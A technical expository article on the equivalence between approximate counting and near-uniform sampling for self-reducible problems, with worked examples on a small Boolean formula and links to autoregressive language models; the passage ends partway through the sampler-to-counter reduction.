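# Sampling, counting and likelihoods: the Jerrum–Valiant–Vazirani equivalence and autoregressive models

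## Generators, evaluators and self-reducible problems

A probability distribution over texts can be used to draw a text at random or to look up the probability of a given text. A language model is a program that represents such a distribution, and people mostly use it to draw texts. It produces a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and another run on the same prompt usually produces a different text. The practical question is whether someone who has a program that generates text can also find the probability that it would generate a particular text. These probabilities are useful, along with samples, for measuring how typical a document is of a model, or how closely a model trained to imitate another matches the original.

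Estimating a text's probability by running the machine repeatedly and counting how often the text appears works only for very short texts. If each of 100 tokens had an even chance of coming next, the passage would have probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and it would take about 10³⁰ runs, on average, to see it once. For a large class of problems, there is a more efficient way to get probabilities from samples. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, proved that for this class drawing a nearly uniform random solution and estimating the number of solutions are equally hard, ignoring polynomial factors in the running time. The number of solutions, N, determines their probabilities because a uniform distribution gives each solution probability 1/N.

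### Generators and evaluators

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) defines the two uses of a distribution separately. Let D be a distribution over strings of n bits. A generator for D is a circuit that takes a string of fair random bits and outputs an n-bit string distributed exactly according to D. An evaluator for D is a circuit that takes an n-bit string y and outputs its probability, D[y], in binary. Both circuits must be small, meaning that their size is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³, for every n. Throughout this literature, "feasible" means polynomial, as opposed to quantities such as 2ⁿ, which double with every added bit. The terms "generator" and "evaluator" also apply to programs and to texts over any alphabet.

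A small example shows how generators and evaluators are related. A generator with a single gate takes two fair random bits a and b and outputs the pair (a, a or b). The output is 11 exactly when a = 1, which holds for two of the four possible inputs, so its probability is 2/4. In general, if a generator G uses r random bits, the probability of y is the number of random inputs on which G outputs y, divided by 2ʳ.

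So a generator always determines the probabilities, and evaluating it is a counting problem. But with r = 300, there are more inputs to check than atoms in the observable universe, and a shortcut need not exist, since Kearns and colleagues give examples of distributions that very simple circuits can generate but that are intractable to evaluate (see the section on when the equivalence applies).

### Deciding, counting and sampling

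The 1986 theorem concerns problems in which every instance has a set of solutions. Formally, such a problem is a relation R, a set of pairs (x, w) in which x encodes an instance and w encodes one of its solutions. R(x) is the set of all solutions of x. The length of a solution must be at most polynomial in the length of its instance, and a polynomial-time program must be able to check whether a proposed w solves x.

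One small instance will do for most purposes. Let x be the formula

(x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3),

where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true). A solution is a string of three bits that makes the formula true. Of the eight strings, five do so: 010, 011, 101, 110 and 111. The other three fail because they leave both variables of some clause at 0.

Mark Jerrum's textbook chapter *Sampling and counting* points out that any such relation defines three tasks: deciding whether a solution exists (here, yes), counting the solutions (here, five), and sampling one uniformly at random (here, each with probability 1/5). The difficulty of one task is a poor guide to the difficulty of another. The five-solution formula has no negations and two variables per clause. Deciding whether a formula of this kind has a solution is trivial, because setting every variable to 1 always works, but counting its solutions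 exactly is #P-complete. Kearns and colleagues rely on this fact in their hardness proof.

#P (read "sharp P"), which Valiant introduced, is the class of all problems of the form "how many solutions does x have?" for relations that meet the two conditions above. The #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class: a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in #P, which hardly anyone expects to exist.

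Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. In the chapter *#P-completeness*, from the same book, Jerrum gives the classic example of perfect matchings in a bipartite graph. (A bipartite graph has two sides with edges only between them, and a perfect matching pairs off all the vertices along edges.) Finding a perfect matching takes polynomial time, but counting them exactly is #P-complete. Exact counting in polynomial time is the exception, and Jerrum can name only a few non-trivial examples, including counting the spanning trees of a graph.

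Rubinfeld and Dour (2026), in *Randomness and Computation*, compare exact and approximate counting for two kinds of formula. A CNF formula is an "and" of "or"-clauses, like the one above but with negations allowed, and a DNF formula is an "or" of "and"-clauses. Exact counting is #P-complete for both. Approximate counting takes only polynomial time for DNF, but for CNF it is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as search problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Rubinfeld and Dour remark that there is no simple overall trend.

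### Two measures of distance

In this theory, total variation distance is the standard measure of how far the distribution of a "nearly uniform" sample is from uniform. For distributions p and q, it is half the sum of |p(y) − q(y)| over all outputs y, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. Oveis Gharan (2024) proves this equality in *Equivalence of Counting and Sampling*. The difference is largest for the event made up of exactly those outputs to which p gives at least as much probability as q, and p's excess over q on these outputs equals its shortfall on the others.

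Suppose a naive program samples solutions of the formula by choosing bits from left to right, tossing a fair coin whenever both values could still lead to a solution. It outputs 010, 011 and 101 with probability 1/4 each, and 110 and 111 with probability 1/8 each. A uniform sampler would output each solution with probability 1/5. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions is 0.15. The event "the output is 010, 011 or 101" shows this gap, since it has probability 0.75 under the naive program and 0.6 under the uniform distribution.

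Total variation distance bounds the error on every event, which is what most users of samples need, but it gives much weaker guarantees about individual outputs. Oveis Gharan warns that when the number of outputs is exponential in n, two distributions can be close in total variation without p(y) being near q(y) for every y. For example, a sampler that is uniform over all but one of 2¹⁰⁰ solutions gives the missing solution probability zero, yet its distance from uniform is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small for any experiment to detect.

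KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) reacts strongly to such omissions. It is the average, over outputs y drawn from p, of log(p(y)/q(y)):

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

Kearns and colleagues use the KL divergence to score learned distributions and explain it in terms of coding. With logarithms to base 2, KL(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits per output needed to encode draws from p with a code designed for q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. If p is uniform on the five solutions and q is the careless program's distribution, the divergence is about 0.078 bits. If q is instead uniform over all eight strings, it is log₂(8/5), or about 0.68 bits. When q is uniform over n-bit strings, the divergence is at most n bits for any p on those strings.

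The order of the two distributions matters. With the careless program as p and the uniform distribution as q, KL(p‖q) is about 0.072 bits, compared with 0.078 in the reverse order. That difference is small, but KL(p‖q) is infinite if q gives probability zero to any output that p can produce, however rare. A small total variation distance therefore does not guarantee a small KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality gives a guarantee in the other direction, since it bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2), with KL in nats. For the careless program, 0.078 bits is about 0.054 nats, which gives a bound of 0.164, compared with the true distance of 0.15.

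### Approximate counters and near-uniform samplers

An approximate counter is a randomised algorithm that takes an instance x and an error tolerance ε > 0 and returns, with probability at least 3/4, a number between (1 − ε)N and (1 + ε)N, where N is the true number of solutions. It must run in time polynomial in the size of x and in 1/ε. Such an algorithm is called a fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme, or FPRAS. For the five-solution formula with ε = 0.1, any answer between 4.5 and 5.5 counts as a success.

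The success probability of 3/4 is easy to raise. *Relationship between Counting and Sampling* (Vigoda, 2006) runs the counter k times and takes the median of the results. The median can miss the target range only if at least half of the runs do, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially with k. By Vigoda's bound, 16 ln(2/β) runs reduce the failure probability to β, so 233 runs are enough for a failure probability of one in a million.

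A near-uniform sampler takes an instance x and a tolerance δ > 0 and returns a solution whose distribution is within total variation distance δ of the uniform distribution on R(x), in time polynomial in the size of x and in log(1/δ). Its technical name is fully polynomial almost uniform sampler, or FPAUS. (Some authors use a stricter notion. Rubinfeld and Agrawal (2006), in *Randomness and Computation*, require the probability of every single solution to be within a factor 1 + ε of 1/N, and they allow time polynomial in 1/ε for it.)

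One reason to accept "nearly" uniform generation is that fair coins cannot always produce an exactly uniform distribution. A program that tosses at most r coins gives every output a probability that is a whole-number multiple of 1/2ʳ, and 1/5 is never such a multiple. The uniform distribution on the five solutions therefore has no generator in the sense of Kearns and colleagues. With ten coins, the closest approximation assigns 205 of the 1,024 outcomes to each of four solutions and 204 to the fifth, at a distance of about 0.0008 from uniform. With twenty coins, the distance falls below one in a million.

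That example also hints at why the two definitions treat precision so differently. A thousandfold improvement took ten more coins, so the number of coins grows logarithmically with precision. In *Sampling and counting*, Jerrum notes that the contrast between 1/ε for counting and log(1/δ) for sampling is deliberate, because bringing a sampling distribution very close to uniform takes little computation, whereas reducing the relative error in a count takes a great deal.

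A sampler can get within a small distance δ of uniform by repeating a trial a few times. Vigoda and Oveis Gharan both build samplers from trials that either produce an exactly uniform solution or fail recognisably. If each trial succeeds more than half the time, the probability that twenty in a row fail is below one in a million. The program outputs something arbitrary only if all twenty fail, so its distance from uniform is also below one in a million. Halving δ takes one more trial.

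A frequency estimate has no such recognisable failures. The error of an average over m samples shrinks like 1/√m, so a relative error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, and reducing the error from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as many.

For many problems, a better counting method almost certainly can't get round this. The number of n-bit solutions is an integer no larger than 2ⁿ, so with a relative error of ε = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ the estimate is off by at most 1/4, and rounding it gives the exact count. A counter whose running time was polynomial in n and log(1/ε) would do this in polynomial time, because log₂(1/ε) is n + 2. Although DNF formulas have an approximate counter, counting their solutions exactly is #P-complete, so a counter this fast would solve a #P-complete problem in randomised polynomial time.

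### Self-reducibility and the tree of prefixes

The theorem applies to self-reducible problems, in which fixing the first symbol of a solution leaves a smaller instance of the same problem. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, trace the notion to Schnorr (1976), in *Optimal Algorithms for Self-Reducible Problems*. In the example, setting x1 = 0 leaves "x2 and (x2 or x3)", and setting x1 = 1 leaves "(x2 or x3)", both formulas in two variables. Putting the fixed bit back in front of a solution to the smaller formula gives a solution to the original, and every solution to the original arises in this way exactly once.

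Setting x1 = 0 leaves the clause "x2", which has only one variable. The family must therefore allow clauses with at most two variables, rather than exactly two, so that the remaining problem still belongs to it.

Rubinfeld and Agrawal reproduce the full definition that Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani used. All solutions of an instance x have the same length, which is computable from x in polynomial time. Another polynomial-time function takes x and the opening symbols of a candidate solution and returns the remaining instance, which must be no longer than x. A string y then solves x exactly when the rest of y solves the remaining instance. Each step may fix several symbols, up to a constant times the logarithm of the length of x. This limit keeps the number of possible openings polynomial, so an algorithm can examine all of them efficiently.

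Some solutions don't look like strings at first, such as the matchings of a graph, which are sets of edges no two of which share a vertex. Vigoda splits the matchings by whether they contain a chosen edge. Those without the edge are the matchings of the graph with that edge deleted, and those with it correspond one to one to the matchings of the graph with both of the edge's endpoints removed.

Repeating the step produces a tree. Its root is the empty prefix, each node below it is a prefix one symbol longer than its parent, and the leaves are complete strings. Label every node with its extension count, the number of solutions that begin with that prefix. For the five-solution formula the labels are these:

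| Prefix | What remains of the formula | Extension count | Share of these solutions in which the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3) | 5 | 3/5 |
| 0 | x2 and (x2 or x3) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | (x2 or x3) | 3 | 2/3 |
| 00 | false | 0 | none |
| 01 | true, with x3 free | 2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | x3 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | true, with x3 free | 2 | 1/2 |

Each internal node's count is the sum of its two children's counts: 5 = 2 + 3, 2 = 0 + 2 and 3 = 1 + 2. A leaf's count is 1 if its string is a solution and 0 otherwise. The prefixes 01 and 11 leave the same remaining instance, but no solution is counted twice because the complete strings below them differ in their first bit.

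Self-reducibility means that every node of the tree is itself an instance of the problem, so a program that counts solutions can find the label of any node. It doesn't need to write out the whole tree, which has 2ⁿ leaves for a formula with n variables.

### The chain rule

The last column of the table contains conditional probabilities. If one draws a solution uniformly at random and learns that it begins with 1, the chance that the next bit is 1 is 2/3, because two of the three solutions that begin with 1 continue that way. The chain rule of probability puts such numbers together. For any distribution p over strings y = y1y2…yn,

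p(y) = p(y1) · p(y2 | y1) · … · p(yn | y1…yn−1),

so the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each conditional on the symbols before it. For the solution 101 the product is 3/5 · 1/3 · 1 = 1/5, as it should be.

An autoregressive model gives these conditional factors directly. It takes a prefix and returns a probability for each possible next token. Most language models are autoregressive. Xu and Sato explain that when p is uniform over the solutions of a self-reducible problem, the probability of the next symbol is the extension count for the prefix with that symbol added, divided by the extension count for the prefix without it. An autoregressive model that had learned the uniform distribution on the five solutions perfectly would return the fractions in the table.

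### The theorem of 1986

For every self-reducible relation whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, an approximate counter exists if and only if a near-uniform sampler exists. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved this by giving one procedure that turns any approximate counter into a sampler and another that turns any near-uniform sampler into a counter. The next two sections present these procedures and their error analysis.

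The theorem does not supply either algorithm, and for some self-reducible problems very probably no efficient one exists. Because its error is bounded relative to the true count, an approximate counter must return exactly 0 when there are no solutions and a positive number when there are some. As Rubinfeld and Dour observe, an approximate counter for CNF formulas would therefore decide, with high probability, whether a formula has a solution, which no known algorithm does in polynomial time. By the equivalence, an efficient near-uniform sampler for CNF formulas is just as unlikely.

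The symmetry between counting and sampling also fails for exact answers. An exact counter still yields an exact sampler, provided that the program can toss coins with any required bias. But an efficient exact sampler does not always yield an efficient exact counter, unless every problem in #P is easy. For example, an efficient procedure can draw solutions of a DNF formula exactly uniformly, but counting them exactly is #P-complete.

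## Drawing a random solution with a counter

A program that can count the solutions below any node of the prefix tree can draw one at random by walking from the root to a leaf. At each node, it picks the next symbol with probability proportional to the number of solutions below the corresponding child. With exact counts, every solution is equally likely to be drawn. Small errors in the counts multiply along the path, and most of the work in proving this half of the equivalence is correcting for them.

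### With an exact counter

N(w) denotes the extension count of a prefix w, so the count for the empty prefix is N, the total number of solutions. At prefix w, the program calls the counter on w0 and w1, then appends 0 with probability N(w0)/(N(w0) + N(w1)) and 1 otherwise. After n such choices, it outputs the resulting n-bit string.

On the five-solution formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3), the program outputs 110 with probability 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5. It outputs 010 with probability 2/5 × 1 × 1/2, which is also 1/5.

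This works for every solution of every instance because each numerator cancels the next denominator:

N(b1)/N · N(b1b2)/N(b1) · … · N(b1…bn)/N(b1…bn−1) = N(b1…bn)/N = 1/N.

The last numerator is 1 because a complete solution has exactly one extension, itself. Rubinfeld and Dour add that the program never enters a branch without solutions, since it chooses such a branch with probability zero. It therefore never has to backtrack. The fair-coin program in the previous section also avoided dead ends, but it chose between branches without regard to how many solutions each contained.

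The program has already computed N(w) when it reaches w, so it needs only one call to get N(w0) and can then find N(w1) by subtraction. A formula with 100 variables takes 101 calls.

The argument also works for solutions that are not bit strings. To draw a random matching of a graph, Oveis Gharan picks an edge, counts the matchings that omit it and those that contain it, and randomly omits or includes the edge with probabilities proportional to those counts. A path of four vertices and three edges has five matchings. Three omit the first edge and two contain it, so the program omits that edge with probability 3/5 and continues on the smaller graph.

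The program has to simulate a coin with bias 3/5 using fair coin tosses. Three tosses give a number from 0 to 7. The program counts 0, 1 or 2 as heads and 3 or 4 as tails, and repeats the three tosses if it gets 5, 6 or 7. The repeats could in principle continue forever, so a program with a fixed time limit must sometimes give up. For this reason, Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, define a uniform generator as a program that may report failure with some probability, but whose output is otherwise exactly uniform.

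### How small counting errors build up

Exact counters are rare, so suppose that every estimate lies between (1 − ε) and (1 + ε) times the true count. In the worst case the counter overestimates the branch that the program takes and underestimates the other one. The probability of that choice is then too high by a factor of at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), and in the opposite case it is too low by at most the same factor. Over n choices the factors multiply, so the probability of a given solution can differ from 1/N by a factor of up to

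((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))ⁿ.

For n = 100 and ε = 0.01 this is about 7.4, so a one per cent error in each count becomes an error of several hundred per cent in the probability of a solution.

To see how much of this can really happen, take an instance in which all 100 bits are free, so that every string is a solution. Let the counter return 1% too much for every prefix that ends in 1 and 1% too little for every prefix that ends in 0. The program then chooses 1 with probability 0.505 at every step. It outputs the string of 100 ones about 2.7 times as often as it should, and the string of 100 zeros about 0.37 times as often, so the first is 7.4 times as likely as the second. (The bound is pessimistic for any single solution here. A factor as large as (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) arises only when the chosen branch holds almost none of the remaining solutions, and that cannot be so at every one of 100 two-way choices,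 because 1/N is never smaller than 2⁻¹⁰⁰.)

Total variation distance grows more slowly, because most strings have about as many ones as zeros and the errors along their paths largely cancel. The distance from uniform is about 0.04 in this example, and about 0.38 with 10,000 free bits and the same counter. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove this kind of growth for a similar example. Their solutions are the strings of length H over the letters a, b and c that do not contain c, and their estimates are too high by a factor 1 + ε whenever a prefix ends in a. The resulting distance is at least of the order of ε√H until it reaches a constant. So for any fixed ε, the simple descent fails on long enough strings, and a tighter proof could not remove the accumulation of error.

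One remedy is a more accurate counter. Rubinfeld and Dour show that a counter with relative error ε = δ/(2n) keeps the probability of every solution below 1/(1 − δ) times its proper value. For n = 100 bits, this error is one part in 20,000 when δ = 0.01 and one part in 200 million when δ is one in a million. If the counter's running time grows like 1/ε², as it does for estimates based on averages, the sampler takes 10⁸ times as long for the smaller δ. This running time is polynomial in 1/δ, so it doesn't meet the requirement that a near-uniform sampler run in time polynomial in log(1/δ).

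### Correcting the finished solution

Valiant and colleagues met the stricter requirement in 1986 by filtering the finished solutions instead of correcting the individual choices. The errors in the estimates are unknown, but the program computed the probability of each choice it made, so it can multiply these numbers to get the exact probability p(y) with which the descent produces the solution y. By discarding y more often when p(y) is high, it can make the distribution of the remaining solutions exactly uniform.

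Sinclair's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2009) gives the details for a counter whose answers are within a factor of 1 + 1/n of the true count, above or below, where n is the depth of the tree. One run goes as follows.

1. Call the counter on the whole instance. From its answer N̂, compute a = 1/(N̂ · (1 + 1/n)²ⁿ⁺¹).
2. Descend from the root, choosing each symbol in proportion to the estimated extension counts, and keep the running product p of the probabilities of the choices made.
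3. On reaching a solution y, output it with probability a/p(y). Otherwise report failure.

A run outputs y with probability p(y) · a/p(y) = a. Since a is the same for all solutions, a solution that is accepted at the last step is exactly uniformly distributed, even if the descent favoured some solutions over others.

The form of a ensures that the probability a/p(y) never exceeds 1. The probability of each choice is off by a factor of at most (1 + 1/n)², because the estimate for the branch taken and the sum of the estimates for both branches can each be off by a factor of 1 + 1/n. Over n choices, p(y) is therefore at least 1/N divided by (1 + 1/n)²ⁿ. The one extra factor of 1 + 1/n in a allows for the error in N̂, which the program uses because N is unknown.

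If the counter returns 4 instead of 3 for the prefix 1 of the five-solution formula and is right everywhere else, the descent picks 1 as its first bit with probability 4/6. It outputs 010 and 011 with probability 1/6 each, and 101, 110 and 111 with probability 2/9 each. The correction works with any a up to 1/6. With a = 1/8, the program accepts 010 and 011 with probability 3/4 and the other solutions with probability 9/16. Every solution then comes out with probability 1/8, and the run fails with probability 3/8.

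In general, a run succeeds with probability N · a, which is at least (1 + 1/n)⁻⁽²ⁿ⁺²⁾. This bound is 0.134 for n = 100 and tends to 1/e², or 0.135, as n grows. The example with the 7.4-fold distortion had almost exactly this accuracy, 1% for 100 bits. A distortion that ruins the plain descent therefore increases the running time of the corrected one by at most a factor of seven or eight, because rejection only has to correct for a constant factor.

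After a failure, the program runs again. With 100 bits, the chance that 97 runs all fail is below one in a million. The number of runs grows with log(1/δ), while the accuracy of the counter stays at 1/n for every δ.

A more accurate counter raises the success rate. For matchings on n vertices, Oveis Gharan requires an error below 1/n³, so each run fails with probability only of order 1/n. This is convenient in a proof but rarely worth the extra running time in practice. For a 100-bit formula, reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% raises the guaranteed success rate from 13% to about 82%, a sixfold gain, but each call takes a hundred times as long if the counter's running time grows like 1/ε².

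Approximate counters are usually randomised and occasionally return an estimate outside the promised range. Then a/p(y) may exceed 1, and since the program can't accept with a probability above 1, y comes out too rarely. Oveis Gharan makes such errors improbable in every call and adds up their probabilities. A run on 100 bits makes about 200 calls, so keeping the total chance of a bad estimate below one in a million means each call may fail with probability at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹. By Vigoda's bound, this takes the median of some 320 repetitions. The number of repetitions also grows logarithmically in the inverse of the allowed failure probability, so the sampler remains efficient, but the small chance of a bad estimate makes its output slightly biased rather than exact.

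### A walk that can step back up

Rejection works well only if the counter is accurate enough. If the counter is accurate only to within a factor of 2, the guaranteed success probability for 100 bits is 2⁻²⁰², or about 10⁻⁶¹. Sinclair puts the limit at an error of order 1/n. Beyond that, the distortion at the leaves is no longer bounded by a constant, and the program may reject almost everything.

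Sinclair and Jerrum (1989), in *Approximate counting, uniform generation and rapidly mixing Markov chains*, found a sampler that works with far cruder counters. It is a random walk on the same tree that can move to shorter prefixes as well as longer ones. Suppose the estimate for every node w is within a factor r of its true extension count, between N(w)/r and r · N(w). The edge between a node and its parent has a weight equal to the node's estimate. At a leaf, the program can check directly whether the string is a solution instead of estimating, so every edge that ends in a solution has weight exactly 1. At each step, the walk follows one of the current node's edges with probability proportional to its weight.

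The downward moves are those of the plain descent. The upward moves supply the correction: if the counter overestimates a branch, the walk enters that branch too often, but the same heavy edge also makes it leave too often. (With a randomised counter the program should store each estimate and reuse it, so that an edge has the same weight from both ends.)

Suppose that on the five-solution formula the counter returns 6 for the prefix 1, twice the true count, and is correct elsewhere. The walk then goes from the root to 1 with probability 6/8 instead of 3/5. But the edges at 1 have weight 6 back to the root, 1 to 10 and 2 to 11, so the walk returns to the root with probability 6/9 instead of 3/6.

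These two errors cancel exactly in the long run. A walk of this kind has a stationary distribution, a distribution over nodes that one more step leaves unchanged, in which each node's probability is proportional to the total weight of its edges. To check this, let D(x) be the total weight at x and D the sum of D(x) over all nodes. If the walk is at x with probability D(x)/D, it crosses an edge of weight w from x to y with probability D(x)/D · w/D(x) = w/D. The probability of crossing from y to x is also w/D, so the flows along each edge balance and the distribution stays the same.

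Each solution is a leaf with a single edge of weight 1, so its stationary probability is 1/D. The walk is therefore uniform over the solutions, whatever the estimates higher up the tree. In the example, D is 36, so each of the five solutions has probability 1/36. With correct counts, D would be 30 and each would have probability 1/30. The overestimate reduces the time the walk spends at the leaves, but by the same amount for each leaf.

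The leaves together have probability N/D, so an upper bound on D gives a lower bound on how often the walk is at a solution. The true extension counts on any level of the tree add up to N, so the estimates on that level add up to at most rN. There are n levels of edges, and D counts every edge twice, once from each end, so D is at most 2rnN and the leaves have probability at least 1/(2rn). For 100 bits and a counter that is off by a factor of 2, the walk is at a solution at least one time in 400.

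We still need to show that the walk approaches its stationary distribution quickly. Every step in a tree changes the depth by one, so a walk from the root is at even depth after an even number of steps and at odd depth after an odd number, and its distribution never converges. To remove this alternation, we let the walk stay where it is with probability 1/2 at each step.

A walk is slow when it has a bottleneck, an edge so light that probability takes a long time to get from one large part of the tree to another. Sinclair measures bottlenecks by imagining that every node x sends π(x)π(y) units of probability to every node y, where π is the stationary distribution. The load on an edge is the total that passes over it, and its capacity is the probability that crosses it in one step of the stationary walk. A general theorem bounds the mixing time, the number of steps needed to get close to the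 stationary distribution, by a constant times the product of the worst ratio of load to capacity, the length of the longest route, and the logarithm of 1/π at the starting node.

In a tree there is only one route between any two nodes, which makes the calculation short. Take the edge above a node y.

- Everything that crosses it in one direction comes from the subtree under y. The load is therefore at most the stationary probability of that subtree, which by the same level-by-level argument is at most 2rn · N(y)/D.
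- The capacity is the weight of the edge divided by D, and the weight is at least N(y)/r. (The lazy steps halve the capacity, which changes only the constant.)

The ratio is thus at most 2r²n, up to that constant. The count N(y) cancels, so an edge above very few solutions is no more congested than one above half of them, since its smaller weight is matched by less flow across it. Routes have at most 2n edges, and the root has stationary probability at least 1/(2r²n), so the mixing time is at most of the order of r²n² log(rn). The n² factor is easiest to explain when the counts are exact. The walk then moves up or down with equal probability at every node between the root and the leaves, and a symmetric walk takes about n² steps to cover a distance n.

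To draw a solution, the program starts at the root and runs the walk for the mixing time. If the walk ends at a solution, the program outputs it. Otherwise it starts again, at most about 2rn times on average. The total is on the order of r³n³ steps, ignoring the logarithm. For r = 2 and n = 100, r³n³ is eight million, whereas the best guarantee for rejection was 10⁶¹ attempts.

The program must fix the number of steps in advance. Sinclair warns that letting the walk run until it hits a leaf, to save restarts, can bias the result. In the small example, with the prefix 1 overestimated as 6, a walk that starts at the root and stops at the first solution it meets outputs 010 and 011 with probability 5/28 each and the other three with probability 6/28 each. The walk must be able to leave a solution again so that the upward moves can fully correct the errors in the estimates. Adding a suitable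 loop from each leaf to itself saves restarts without introducing this bias, because it holds the walk at the solutions longer without preferring any of them.

The running time is polynomial in r, so it remains polynomial in the size of the instance even if the error factor r is itself a polynomial in that size. Together with the opposite reduction, which builds a counter from a sampler, this gives what Sinclair calls an all-or-nothing result. If a polynomial-time algorithm can count the solutions of a self-reducible problem to within a factor of 1,000, or even n¹⁰⁰⁰, then the walk turns it into a near-uniform sampler, and the sampler yields a counter with any desired relative error ε. A self-reducible counting problem therefore either has an efficient counter for any desired relative error or has no efficient algorithm that is accurate to within any polynomial factor. For optimisation problems,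 by contrast, the accuracy of the best efficient algorithm varies, such as within a constant factor of the optimum for some problems and within a logarithmic factor for others. Rohatgi and colleagues have since applied the walk to language models (see "Sampling under a constraint with estimated continuation masses").

### Uniform generation for any NP relation

All of these samplers need a counter, and problems such as CNF satisfiability probably have no efficient one. One can still ask how much extra computational power would be enough to sample the solutions of every NP relation, that is, every relation whose solutions are short and easy to check.

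Complexity theorists measure such power with oracles, hypothetical subroutines that answer any question of a given kind in one step. An NP oracle decides whether a formula has a solution, and hence any question of the form "is there a short string that passes this fast test?" A Σ₂ᵖ oracle (read "sigma-two-p") decides questions with a second condition nested inside the first, such as "is there a string y such that every string z passes this test together with y?" Theorists believe these questions are harder.

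Stockmeyer had shown that oracles make approximate counting possible. The blog post *stockmeyers approximate counting method* (2009) states his theorem for a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle, which finds the number of solutions to within a factor of 2. If a formula has N solutions, k copies of it on separate variables have Nᵏ solutions together, so the k-th root of the algorithm's estimate for Nᵏ is within a factor of 2^(1/k) of N. Seventy copies bring the error below 1%, which is enough for the rejection method on 100 bits. The relation need not be self-reducible here, because the extension counts of any NP relation are the solution counts of another NP relation, whose instances are pairs of an original instance and a prefix.

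As Bellare and colleagues recount, this left two results in 1986. With an NP oracle, the counter was randomised and occasionally wrong, so the output was only almost uniform. The reduction gave exactly uniform solutions when it used Stockmeyer's approximate counter, which avoided that risk but needed a stronger Σ₂ᵖ oracle.

Bellare and colleagues dropped the counter and achieved exactly uniform sampling with only an NP oracle. Their procedure scatters the solutions into many small cells and draws from one cell. Let the solutions be strings of n bits. The oracle can determine whether there are more than 2n² solutions, because a list of 2n² + 1 of them would be a short, checkable proof. If there are at most 2n², the program uses further queries to recover them all bit by bit, then picks one at random.

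If there are more, the program chooses a random hash function, which assigns every string to a cell. The function comes from a random polynomial over a finite field, which spreads any n strings independently. The program starts with few cells and doubles their number until the oracle confirms that no cell holds 2n² or more solutions. With probability at least 0.9, every cell then holds at least n²/2 solutions. The program picks a cell at random, uses the oracle to list the s solutions in it, and draws a random number j between 1 and 2n². If j is at most s, it outputs the j-th solution on the list. Otherwise it fails.

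Suppose that n = 64 and there are 2⁴⁰ solutions. Then n² is 4,096, and the search typically stops at 2²⁸ cells, which hold an average of 4,096 solutions each. The program outputs a particular solution if it picks that solution's cell, with probability 2⁻²⁸, and then its position on the list, with probability 1/8,192. The product is 2⁻⁴¹ for every solution, whether its cell is full or sparse. Like the rejection step of 1986, the last step discards some runs, here half of them, so that solutions in sparse cells are no more likely to be drawn than others. In general, a run fails with probability at most 0.8, so the chance that 62 runs all fail is less than one in a million.

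Bellare and colleagues note that a generator for all NP relations needs at least NP power, because it can find a solution to any formula that has one. Almost uniform samples would have been good enough for most of the applications they list. An exception is the perfect zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Even a tiny statistical leak is ruled out, and an almost uniform sampler would introduce one. With the exact generator, any type of statement that has such a proof has one whose prover is a randomised polynomial-time program with an NP oracle. Earlier work required a Σ₂ᵖ oracle.

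## Estimating a count with a sampler

The other half of the equivalence uses a near-uniform sampler to estimate the number of solutions. Starting at the root of the prefix tree, the program uses samples to estimate the share of solutions in each branch, moves into one branch, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf. It then multiplies the inverses of the estimated shares for the branches it took to estimate the count.

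### Why guessing fails

The simplest way to estimate a count is to draw n-bit strings at random, check whether each is a solution, and multiply the fraction that are by 2ⁿ, the total number of strings. This needs no sampler for the solutions. It works for the five-solution formula, where five of every eight draws succeed on average, but not when solutions are rare.

A path of 100 edges has about 9.3 × 10²⁰ matchings (a Fibonacci number) but 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets of edges, so only one random set in 1.4 billion is a matching. The count can be estimated by multiplying the fraction of random sets that are matchings by the total number of sets. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity lies more than two standard deviations from its mean at most a quarter of the time. By this bound, getting within 10% of the count with probability 3/4 takes about 5 × 10¹¹ random sets. A path of 200 edges takes nearly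 10²¹. *On sampling and approximate counting* (Jerrum, 2018) compares this method to throwing darts. The hits are exactly uniform over the matchings, but the running time is exponential.

*Approximate Counting Via Markov Chains* (Aldous, 1992) makes the same point about volumes. Suppose a convex body in n dimensions lies inside a ball of radius r. Estimating the body's share of the ball in one step typically takes on the order of rⁿ random points. Using a chain of nested bodies, each filling a sizeable part of the one before, reduces this to the order of (n log r)³. For r = 10 and n = 20, these are 10²⁰ and about 100,000, ignoring constants. An exponentially small share can therefore be estimated in polynomial time as a product of moderate ratios.

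### One branch at a time

For solutions written as bit strings, the reduction goes as follows.

1. Run the sampler many times and measure the share of samples that begin with 0 and with 1.
2. Fix the commoner bit and record its share.
3. Do the same with the remaining instance, until every bit has a value.
4. Return the product of the inverses of the recorded shares.

On the five-solution formula, with exact shares, the program fixes the first bit to 1 (share 3/5), the second to 1 (share 2/3), and the third to either value (share 1/2). Multiplying the reciprocals of these shares gives 5/3 · 3/2 · 2 = 5. The product telescopes as it did for the descent with a counter, but here the shares are the input and the count is the output.

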